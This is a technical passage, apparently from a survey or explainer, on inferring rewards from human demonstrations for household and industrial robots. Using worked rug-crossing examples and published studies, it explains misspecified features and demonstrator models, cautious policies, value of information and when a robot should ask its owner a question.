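A prior from a large model saves the owner from giving demonstrations, but the information still comes from data. The model learned that water damages laptops, for example, from what many people have written. Such a prior is a good substitute for demonstrations of risks that most households share, especially those too dangerous to demonstrate, but it reveals little about what one owner wants. The risk-map paper similarly relies on ChatGPT to cover new objects, but warns that ChatGPT's ratings are "not necessarily human-aligned" and uses the videos to bring the scores closer to people's behaviour.

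The rug example shows both the benefit and the risk of using a language model's prior. Suppose the model identifies the rug as an expensive kind and assigns a prior probability of 0.7 to a penalty of 20 and 0.1 to each of the other three penalties. The average cost of crossing the rug in the new room is 16.6, while the tiled detour costs 16. A robot that plans with the average reward would therefore take the detour before seeing any demonstrations, whereas with equal priors it needs nine demonstrations.

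But if this owner's penalty is really 5, the robot wastes 9 on every trip. More demonstrations of detours in the original room would make the error slightly worse, but one demonstration of the owner crossing the rug in the room where the tiled route costs 10 would correct it.

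## When only new information helps

Neither more detours in the original room nor more caution could correct the language model's mistaken prior. Caution helps a robot act well on the posterior it has, but it can't correct a wrong posterior or create a safe option where none exists.

### The hazard is missing from the model

Suppose the floor robot's owner doesn't mind wheels on the rug but won't let the robot disturb the dog, which sleeps there about half the time. The robot has no feature for the dog. In 20 demonstrations in the original room, the owner steers over the rug ten times and around it ten times. With β = 1 and equal priors, the robot assigns 99.8% probability to a rug penalty of 1, so it crosses on every trip, even when the dog is there. A more cautious setting changes nothing, because crossing is best under almost every reward the robot still treats as possible. The robot also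 passes the regret test, with a bound of 0.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that even methods with a full posterior assume that one of the candidate rewards is right. To address this, they infer β together with the reward weights. If a person's actions look poor under every candidate reward, low values of β become more probable, and at a low β the demonstrations hardly change the robot's beliefs about the weights. In the dog example, the 20 trips are about 11 times more likely under random choice (β = 0) than under a penalty of 1 with β = 1.

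To test the idea, the researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features included the distances to the table and the laptop, but not the distance to the person.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Inference from one demonstration | Inference from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Laptop matters, high β (10 of 12 people) | Laptop matters, fairly high β |
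| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear preference, low β | No clear preference, even lower β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some paths: laptop matters, high β. Others: no clear preference, low β | Leans towards the laptop, low β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several possible preferences | Table matters, fairly high β |

From the second starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot inferred the wrong conclusion from those paths with high confidence, and only paths that ignored the laptop lowered its confidence. Low confidence also doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. The best way to stay close to the table was to lower the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as a mistake.

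In a separate study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot estimated β for each push as

k / (2κ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and κ is the weight on effort. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower the arm, so it gets a low β and the robot largely ignores it. When people corrected something the robot had no feature for, such as the angle of the cup, this gave significantly lower regret than a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the feature, the two methods performed about the same. The robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright, but it learned fewer wrong lessons from being pushed.

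Someone therefore has to add the missing feature. A longer feature list makes a gap less likely but also harder to notice, because with more features, some combination of weights can explain almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect that exposing the gap would then take many more demonstrations, and varied ones. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that includes only some of the relevant features can lead to an arbitrarily bad policy.

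### The demonstrator does not behave as assumed

A wrong β can mislead a robot even if it has all the right features. Suppose the rug penalty is 5 but the owner is careless, with a true β of 0.1. The owner then takes the detour on about 57% of trips, or 11 out of 20. A robot that assumes β = 1 becomes 99.9% sure that the penalty is 1, because its model predicts that an owner with a penalty of 5 would almost never cross. Even with λ = 0, it crosses the original room at a true cost of 7, when the detour costs 4. With the correct β, the robot infers from the same 20 trips probabilities of 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40 for penalties of 0, 1 and 5, and takes the detour.

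Estimating β would solve that problem, but it doesn't help with a consistent bias, such as an owner's habit of taking the detour.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. If actions can take any value in a range, there is always a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose true reward is so different from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half its maximum. However, the proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

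The second result needs an extra assumption, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. In that case,

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average difference between the demonstrator's real choices and the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence, and c is larger when choices respond more strongly to the weights. A better model of the demonstrator then guarantees a smaller limit on the error.

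Experiments supported the more hopeful result. In three gridworlds where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated this risk or cared too much about immediate reward. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the demonstrators' choices moved away from the model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer the landing pad's position. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, so a robot that took them for experts could infer the wrong position. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the model.

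Skalse and Abate are less optimistic. They proved that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues assumed that a single reward fits the data best, and measured error as the distance between reward weights, which can be small even when the rewards are very different in practice.

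The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues' limit on D for a wrong discount factor is proportional to

|γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

where γ is the assumed factor and γ\* the demonstrator's. For 0.99 and 0.95, this turns a difference of 0.04 into 80, so the guarantee says little about long tasks.

More behaviour of the same kind may not reveal the bias. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learners which infer a person's reward and biases together, and prefer simple explanations, always face some simple explanations that are badly wrong. Watching the person do a task whose aim the robot already knows is more useful, because the robot can then measure their mistakes directly. Bobu and colleagues did this for pushes. They told people what to correct, then used the recordings to learn which values of β to expect when the robot had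 the relevant feature and when it did not.

### Rewards that repetition cannot separate

Even with the right features and an accurate model of the demonstrator, many rewards can remain possible. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe the set of rewards that fit an expert who may fall short of the best possible return by up to U:

{R : J\*(R) − J_E(R) ≤ U}

Here J\*(R) is the best possible return under reward R and J_E(R) is the expert's return. In the original room, a detour by a perfect expert (U = 0) is consistent with every rug penalty of 2 or more. If the expert's return may fall up to 1 below the best possible, the detour is consistent with every penalty of 1 or more. In both cases, the penalty has no upper limit, however often the expert repeats the detour.

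Calculating J\* requires knowing where the other actions would have led, which a robot that has only recordings may not know. If no recording shows whether the shortcut is open, the detour may have been the only way through, and then every penalty fits the demonstration. Because fixed recordings usually cover only part of the environment, Lazzati and colleagues developed separate, "robust" definitions for them.

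*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows what repeated demonstrations can't determine under the maximum-entropy model, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality. It shows that using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly. For an owner with β = 1 and a rug penalty of 5, this gives the detour a reward of −0.05 and the shortcut −3.05. The difference of 3 is correct, so this reward is enough to choose a route in the original room. But it doesn't separate the rug penalty from the time and energy the shortcut takes, so it can't guide the robot in the new room, where the tiled route costs 16.

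Skalse and Abate similarly conclude that, for all the standard demonstrator models, the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the robot learned the reward, but the reward may not transfer safely to other environments. An engineer can remove the ambiguity in the maximum-entropy model by specifying the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, in every state, but that information has to come from outside the demonstrations.

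Varied situations can shrink the set even if the demonstrator is imperfect. Suppose the owner crosses the rug in the room where the tiled route costs 10, and the robot knows only that the owner's choices never lose more than 2. The penalty is then at most 10, which rules out 20. Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a finite number of demonstrators with sufficiently varied coverage can identify the right set, even if none of them is close to optimal.

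A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

ε < m / N

where ε is the most the demonstrator may fall short of the best policy, m is the share of their time spent on new combinations of state and action, and N is the number of combinations already covered. The formula assumes rewards that add up to 1. If earlier demonstrations cover 50 combinations and the new demonstrator spends 20% of the time on others, ε must be below 0.004. This is demanding, but a demonstrator who misses the threshold may still help.

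The method also matters. Kim and colleagues constructed datasets that almost determine the right set of rewards, yet maximum-entropy and ranking methods still infer a reward from them that is wrong by at least a fixed amount.

An experiment by Merker and colleagues shows that repeating demonstrations can add little. Twelve people each gave a real robot arm three demonstrations per task on top of a fixed initial set. Without guidance, these additional demonstrations changed the robot's normalised reward by −0.018. The change was almost the same (−0.016) when people first watched the robot attempt the task, but it was +0.021 when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. The robot always named the right feature, which might not happen outside an experiment.

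### How much data a cautious policy needs

A robot can act well without resolving every uncertainty. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings that include the rewards, has a precise result of this kind. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains it with a choice between options whose average rewards are uncertain.

For example, suppose 100 recorded detours show that the detour's average return is between −4.2 and −3.8. A single recorded crossing shows only that the crossing's average is between −12 and 8. The best estimate for crossing is −2, so a robot that relies on best estimates crosses. A pessimistic robot compares the lower limits, −4.2 and −12, and takes the detour.

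Let R(a) be the true value of option a, R⁻(a) its lower limit and â the option with the highest lower limit. Then, for any option a,

R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − R⁻(a)

This holds because R(â) is at least R⁻(â), which is at least R⁻(a), so how much worse the robot can do than option a depends only on how precisely the data measure a. In the example, the pessimistic robot's choice is at most 0.4 worse than the detour, however uncertain the crossing is.

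For tasks with many steps, the corresponding limit on how much worse a pessimistic robot can do than a policy π is proportional to √(C_π / n), where n is the number of recorded steps and C_π measures how poorly the recordings cover the situations that π visits. For a robot that relies on best estimates, the limit uses the largest C of any policy it might choose. If each of 20 steps offers two actions and every sequence leads somewhere different, the largest C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, whatever the data. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to C, so a pessimistic robot can need far less because the data only has to cover one good policy well, rather than every policy the robot might choose.

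This guarantee doesn't directly apply to demonstrations, because they don't record rewards. The floor robot can rely on the detour in the original room because the owner chose it there, but it has no such demonstration for either route in the new room. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate value functions include the true one for every policy, so a missing feature can invalidate it.

### No acceptable option

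Caution also works only if at least one option is tolerable under every likely reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows how pessimism can fail without one. The paper studies how to choose among several responses from a generative model, such as a language model, when each response is either acceptable or not. If each response has at least a 10% chance of being acceptable, 30 responses include at least one acceptable one about 95% of the time, but the selector still has to identify it.

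A pessimistic selector picks a response that is acceptable under every reward function that fits the training data. This works if the responses have a known order, for example from mild to bold, and only the cut-off is unknown, because the mildest available response is then always acceptable.

In another example, every prompt has the same two possible responses. The first is acceptable for every prompt except possibly one, and the selector doesn't know which prompt that is. For a new prompt, only the first response is acceptable under some of the remaining rewards, and only the second under others. The pessimistic selector therefore scores both 0 and can't return a good one, although the first is almost always acceptable. A single rare exception makes it fail, much as one very unlikely reward can determine the behaviour of a robot that plans for the worst case. A selector that used probabilities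 could still choose the first response.

Hanneke and colleagues instead train a model to compare pairs of responses, then run a tournament in which the response with the most wins is chosen. If B responses are unacceptable and the model always prefers an acceptable response to an unacceptable one, each acceptable response wins at least B comparisons and each unacceptable one wins at most B − 1, so the winner is acceptable. The method needs labelled examples, and its guarantee requires a number of them that grows roughly with the square of the number of responses.

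All of a robot's options can also be unacceptable. Suppose the owner of the new room won't accept a loss of more than 10. After two detours in the original room, crossing could lead to a loss of 22 and the tiled detour leads to a loss of 16, so both exceed the limit. A CVaR method would still choose the detour, because it ranks the options without checking whether the best one is good enough. An engineer can detect the problem by comparing the CVaR of the most cautious policy with the owner's limit. Stopping may be safe for a floor robot, but not for a robot carrying a pan of hot oil.

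One demonstration in the room where the tiled route costs 10 could make the trip possible. If the owner crossed the rug there, crossing the new room would almost certainly cost at most 7. If the owner took the tiles, the robot should not make the trip.

### The robot's skill and surroundings

A robot can know exactly what its owner wants and still fail to do it. Suppose the floor robot is certain that the rug penalty is 5, so it expects a total penalty of 7 for crossing the new room. If it gets stuck on one crossing in five and each rescue adds a penalty of 50, the average total is 17, which is worse than the detour. Planning cautiously over rewards doesn't help, because the planner assumes under every reward sample that the robot gets across. The robot needs test drives on a similar rug, or a planner that also accounts for uncertainty about its movements.

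A robot that is wrong about its surroundings can also infer the wrong reward. Suppose a sticking door adds 3 to the cost of the shortcut in the original room, and the owner knows this but the robot does not. A perfect expert with no objection to the rug would take the detour, because it costs 4 and the shortcut costs 5. The robot would attribute the detour to the rug and conclude that the penalty is 5 or 20. It could correct this mistake by driving through the door once, but not by watching more demonstrations.

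In an unfamiliar environment, even a small difference between the true and learned rewards can greatly reduce a robot's performance. Hong and colleagues could not put a limit on this loss without knowing where the robot would work, so they analyzed only errors in the reward itself.

### Safe but useless

A cautious robot may avoid harm by doing its job badly. In the new room, the detour has an average regret of 4.7 per trip, or about 470 over 100 trips.

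Caution can also prevent the robot from learning that it is too cautious. Jiang and Xie contrast pessimism, which keeps a learner close to its existing data, with the optimism that makes other learners explore. If a floor robot always stays on the tiles, its owner has no reason to tell it that crossing the rug would have been fine.

A higher λ would stop the detours but put the rug at risk, whereas a demonstration in a more informative room could show whether crossing the rug is acceptable.

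## Deciding between caution and another question

A demonstration in a more informative room is worth requesting if it would reduce the robot's expected loss enough to justify the effort of giving it. The reduction depends on the value of information, which is the difference between the robot's expected loss now and its expected loss if it knew more about the rug penalty.

### What knowing the penalty is worth

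In the new room, where the tiled detour costs 16, a cautious robot that has seen two detours takes the tiles on every trip. A robot that knew the penalty would cross the rug if it was 5 or less and take the tiles if it was 20. Averaged over the posterior, this would cost

0.0071 × 2 + 0.0363 × 3 + 0.4551 × 7 + 0.5015 × 16 = 11.33

| Robot | Average cost per trip | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
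| Cautious (always takes the tiles) | 16 | 16 |
| Average-reward (always crosses the rug) | 14.34 | 22 |
| Knows the penalty | 11.33 | 16 |

Knowing the penalty therefore lowers the average cost per trip by 4.67 for the cautious robot and by 3.01 for the average-reward robot. Without knowing it, the cautious robot could lower its average cost by 1.66 by crossing, but if the penalty is 20, its cost would be 22 on every trip. If it knows the penalty, its cost never exceeds 16. Caution can limit harm without new data, but the robot needs more information to regain the performance it gives up without taking on the risk again.

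The 4.67 is also the detour's average regret, because for any policy, the value of knowing the true reward equals the policy's average regret under the posterior. A robot that has drawn reward samples to test whether its demonstrations suffice can therefore average the regrets from that test to find how much reward it expects to lose by not knowing the true reward.

If a demonstration takes owner time worth 100 units and reveals the rug penalty, the savings make up for that time after 22 trips for the cautious robot and 34 for the average-reward robot. In the original room, where the detour is almost certainly right, knowing the penalty would save only 0.05 units per trip, so making up for the same demonstration would take 1,980 trips. The calculation requires someone to express the owner's time in the same units as the rug penalty. That time should include preparation, which can take longer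 than the recording itself.

### How much one demonstration reveals

A real demonstration may not settle the matter. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit, from the value of the imperfect evidence that a robot would actually receive. To calculate the second, the robot considers each possible answer, works out what it would do next, and averages the results:

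value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (expected return after that answer) − expected return now

The robot should ask a question when this value, multiplied by the number of trips the answer affects, exceeds the penalty for asking. *MIGU* (2026) uses the same comparison for a single task. Its robot asks one clarifying question about an ambiguous instruction only if the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for the question, is better than that of acting immediately.

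The table applies the formula to three possible demonstrations, with β = 1 and a price of 100.

| Where the owner demonstrates | Value per trip, cautious robot | Value per trip, average-reward robot | Trips to pay off, cautious robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New room (tiles cost 16) | 4.66 | 3.00 | 22 |
| Room where the tiles cost 10 | 4.47 | 2.81 | 23 |
| Original room (tiles cost 4) | 0.63 | 0 | 160 |

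A demonstration in the new room would nearly settle whether the owner's penalty is 5 or 20, because an owner with a penalty of 5 would almost certainly cross and an owner with a penalty of 20 would almost certainly take the tiles. Another demonstration in the original room would not help the average-reward robot, which would cross the new room whichever route the owner took. It could help the cautious robot if the owner took the shortcut, but the chance of that is only about 5%.

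Answers can also be wrong. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), Pathak and Krishna studied a simulated arm that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 and a question costs 3. The simulated person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

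acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should therefore ask a question when p is below about 0.59. If the penalty for asking is only 1, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

With the same error rates, asking the floor robot's owner whether it may cross the new room would be worth 3.58 per trip instead of 4.67, so making up for a question penalty of 100 would take 28 trips. A wrong answer could lead the robot to cross a valuable rug on every later trip, so the robot should keep accepting corrections.

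Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models on this decision, and none changed how often it asked based on the penalty for asking. Three asked every time or nearly every time even when the penalty was high, and another asked in only 19–29% of episodes even when it was low. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties. They did not test the strongest available models, but an engineer can use the formula with any model whose accuracy is known.

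A robot should also check whether it can find the answer without asking a person. In the same study, a classifier using force readings was 99% accurate at identifying why an object had slipped from the gripper, compared with 55% for the best classifier using camera images. A floor robot can similarly measure its grip on a rug, but it can't measure its owner's preferences this way.

### Asking where regret could be largest

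A robot that can ask only a few questions needs to choose the situations carefully. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed asking where the robot's current policy might do worst. Their method, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For each possible starting state, calculate that policy's regret under every sampled reward, and take the 95% mark.
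3. Ask the person what to do in the state with the highest value.
4. Update the posterior and repeat until the highest value is below a chosen threshold.

After two detours, the floor robot's best guess for the penalty is 20, so its policy is to take the tiles in both rooms. The 95th percentile of regret is 0 in the original room and 9 in the new one, so ActiveVaR would ask about the new room.

This differs from asking wherever the robot is most uncertain. In one small gridworld, every route from the right-hand side passed through a blue square. With an earlier method, Active Sampling, the robot kept asking about states there because it was unsure what the person would do. With ActiveVaR, it moved on to asking about a yellow square that it could avoid, since no answer about the blue square could improve the route.

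ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than Active Sampling or random questions on random gridworlds with 64 squares and 48 features. In another version tested, the robot shows a path and the person marks its good and bad parts. An earlier method, ARC, learned more from each of these questions but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. A person can't wait 14 minutes between questions, so ActiveVaR is more practical even though it may need more answers.

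The advantage over random questions depends on how rare informative situations are. It was small in the random gridworlds, where almost any path revealed something. In a gridworld with a barrier, asking random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst regret below 0.01.

In a driving simulator, ActiveVaR started with 5, 10 or 20 steps of safe driving and chose which situations to ask about next. With more initial driving, it chose rarer situations that the earlier steps had not covered. This test had no true reward, so it shows that the questions were sensible but not how much they improved the driving.

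In the table-setting task, which is closer to household work, a robot learned to place a vase in the centre of a table or a spoon in a bowl. Before each question, it considered 50 possible arrangements of the other objects and chose the one where its placement might be furthest from the right position. Over 100 trials, this gave smaller average errors than choosing an arrangement at random, and the 95% bound stayed above the largest actual error. The researchers generated the demonstrations by computer and then tried the learned rewards on a real robot, so the results don't show how well people would answer.

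*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later found that ActiveVaR roughly matched newer methods when the robot could start from any square. With only two possible starting squares, a method that gave more weight to squares the robot would visit did much better. The paper also tested a method that asks wherever the person's next action is hardest to predict. This method kept choosing a "jail" square that the robot could never leave. The person's answers there were unpredictable because every action was equally good, so the robot learned nothing from them.

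Robots can also choose the environment in which to request a demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses among environments that respond differently to the same actions. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations chosen using QVIRL's posterior were also more useful than random ones, but choosing the starting state saved only about 13% in Trinh and colleagues' gridworld and driving tasks.

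### Telling the person what the robot doesn't know

The right situation may not be enough if the person doesn't know what to pay attention to. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), the method that Merker and colleagues used for the coffee-carrying robot, looks for features that the first demonstrations neglected. It has five steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
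2. Compare this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either tried to control the feature or ignored it. A cup that stays upright in every recording was probably held that way on purpose, while widely varying distances from a laptop suggest that the person was not controlling them.
3. Find the most probable set of neglected features, after a language model has removed those that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple.
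4. Name the neglected features and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Fit one set of reward weights to all the demonstrations, relying mainly on the new ones for the named features and on the original ones for the rest.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations and could request up to five more. When the first ten neglected the cup's angle, the person or the laptop, the robot learned faster and ended with a better reward using ASQ than when it asked about features at random. The gain was smaller for height above the table, because the original demonstrations already led to good behaviour there.

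In the study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the feature turned a small decline in the robot's reward into a small gain. But most of this gain came from step 5. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the explained ones also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to every group, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The explanation therefore helped mainly by changing how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations, so better inference again made the same data more useful.

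The explanation did not make teaching significantly easier. Average workload scores were 25.6 with the explanation and 28.1 without guidance. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot try first, and two preferred no guidance. The wording was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as they could.

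In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, in which the person watches two movements and picks the better one. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. In simulation, the learned reward was 13.0% better than a standard comparison method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a study with another 12 people, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them worked best.

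People also found comparisons much less physically demanding, rating them 3.8, while people in the earlier study who moved the arm by hand rated that 31.7. Total workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for moving the arm, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Directing attention to one feature can hide the trade-off the robot needs to learn. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explained comparisons helped at first, but the reward then got worse because the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the others. If the floor robot asked the owner to think only about the rug, an owner with a penalty of 5 and one with a penalty of 20 would both choose the tiles, so the question also has to mention the length of the detour.

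### Rankings, corrections and yes-or-no answers

When there are only two routes, asking the owner which one they prefer can provide as much evidence as a demonstration. If the owner answers as reliably as they drive, the likelihood is the same for both. The owner can answer from pictures on a phone, so nobody has to bring the robot to the new room. If the question costs 5 units instead of 100, its benefit covers that cost on the second trip.

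The question should be easy to answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would divide the possible speeds neatly in half, but nobody could tell the two movements apart. Their method chooses the question with the largest value of

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward)

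The second term is large when the person would find it hard to choose between the options. For example, if the floor robot asked about a room where the tiled route cost 7, an owner with a penalty of 5 would find both routes equally good and might pick either.

Bıyık and colleagues' robot stops asking when the expected information from the best question is less than its cost. A comparison in the new room would give the floor robot 0.99 bits of information about the penalty, and one in the original room would give it 0.15 bits. But the comparison in the original room would not help the average-reward robot, because no answer would change its route. The saving per trip is therefore a better basis for deciding whether to ask.

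Corrections take little effort from a person who is already watching, but the robot has to start doing something wrong first. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) treats a correction as evidence that the new movement is better than what the robot was about to do, but not necessarily the best possible. The method also uses the correction's timing, assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person stepped in. In tests on 876 corrections from a study with 120 people, comparing the corrected and planned movements was particularly useful for inferring the goal, while the timing helped predict when people would intervene. Combining the comparison with the timing worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald did not control a robot with what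 the method learned.

If the owner steers the floor robot off the rug in the new room, they prefer the detour's loss of 16 to crossing, so the penalty must be 20. The same correction in the original room shows only that the penalty is probably above 2. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares acting and then receiving a correction with asking first. Crossing the new room once has an average loss of 14.34, less than the detour, and could reveal the penalty without a question. This is a good choice if the owner is watching and can accept a single loss of 22, but not if one crossing could ruin the rug.

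The robot can also ask questions during the task. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the robot asks the person to choose between two possible next actions, but only when the calculated value of the answer exceeds a threshold.

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022) built INQUIRE, a system that chooses among four kinds of feedback. They assumed the costs in the table rather than measuring them.

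| Feedback | What the person does | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shows the whole movement | 20 |
| Correction | Changes a movement the robot proposes | 15 |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two movements | 10 |
| Yes or no | Accepts or rejects one movement | 5 |

In tests with a simulated teacher, when all four query types had the same cost, INQUIRE usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. With the costs in the table, it asked more yes-or-no questions. The system divides expected information by the logarithm of the cost, so it chooses a demonstration over a yes-or-no question once the demonstration is about 1.9 times as informative, even though its cost is four times as high. An engineer who wants to save the person's time may prefer to divide by the cost itself.

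INQUIRE had its largest advantage over methods that used only one kind of feedback when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting state. Repeated demonstrations from that state were nearly identical, but comparisons could still show the person new options. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, when the robot chooses its comparisons by expected information, asking for demonstrations first gains at least as much information as any other order.

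None of these answers helps if the robot is missing the feature that matters. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave a robot one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. A robot that knew only two of the three relevant features did worse as it received more answers, because it attributed them to the features it knew. If the floor robot's owner is worried about the dog, more questions about the rug could mislead the robot in the same way.

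### A procedure for deciding

An engineer can combine these methods in the following order:

1. **Check the features and the fallback.** Ask the person what could go wrong and whether the robot can measure it. Find out whether the robot can safely stop, wait or hand over the task.
2. **Infer the possible rewards.** Calculate a posterior from the existing demonstrations and repeat the calculation with other plausible values of β.
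3. **Choose a cautious policy.** Let the person who would bear the loss decide how much average performance to give up for safety.
4. **Test the policy.** If its cost in the worst cases exceeds what that person will accept, the robot must ask or use the fallback, whatever the question costs. If only the regret is too high, the policy is safe but may be wasteful.
5. **Estimate what caution costs.** Multiply the policy's average regret by the number of times the robot will do the task. This is the most that any answer could be worth.
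6. **Ask if the answer is worth more than its price.** Choose the situation and type of feedback with the largest expected saving after subtracting the cost of asking. Then return to step 2.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner finds a new rug and assigns equal probability to the owner wanting it cleaned or left alone. Skipping the rug is a safe fallback, but it loses 2 units per run if the owner wants the rug cleaned, or 1 unit per run on average. Sending a yes-or-no question to the owner's phone carries a penalty of 5 units, which daily runs would recover in less than a week. The 100-unit penalty for requesting a demonstration would take more than three months to recover. The vacuum cleaner should therefore skip the rug and send the question, but not request a demonstration.

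A **warehouse arm** repeats the same task far more often. Suppose it handles 5,000 boxes a day and moves them slowly because it doesn't know whether small dents matter. If this adds an average of one second per box, the arm loses 83 minutes a day. Spending an hour of a supervisor's time to settle the question would pay for itself on the first day if that hour cost as much as an hour of the arm's time, and after eight days if it cost ten times as much. The arm can learn from its own force sensors how hard it can squeeze a box before it dents. The supervisor only needs to rank photographs of dented boxes by how fit they are to send, starting with the types of box for which a wrong guess would cost most.

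For a **patient-lifting robot**, the first and fourth steps matter most. Its features may not include a sore shoulder, a tube or sudden dizziness, so a carer has to check for these before each lift. A carer can take over before the lift begins, but stopping halfway may be dangerous. If even the most cautious lift could exceed the agreed limit on harm, the robot should not start, even if trying would take little time or money. The patient can compare videos of different holds or answer yes-or-no questions, and staff can demonstrate difficult lifts with a mannequin. A patient who stays for only a few days may not need enough lifts to justify a question about efficiency, but the robot still has to ask any question that determines whether the lift is safe. It should ask before it takes the patient's weight, because a correction during the lift could come too late.
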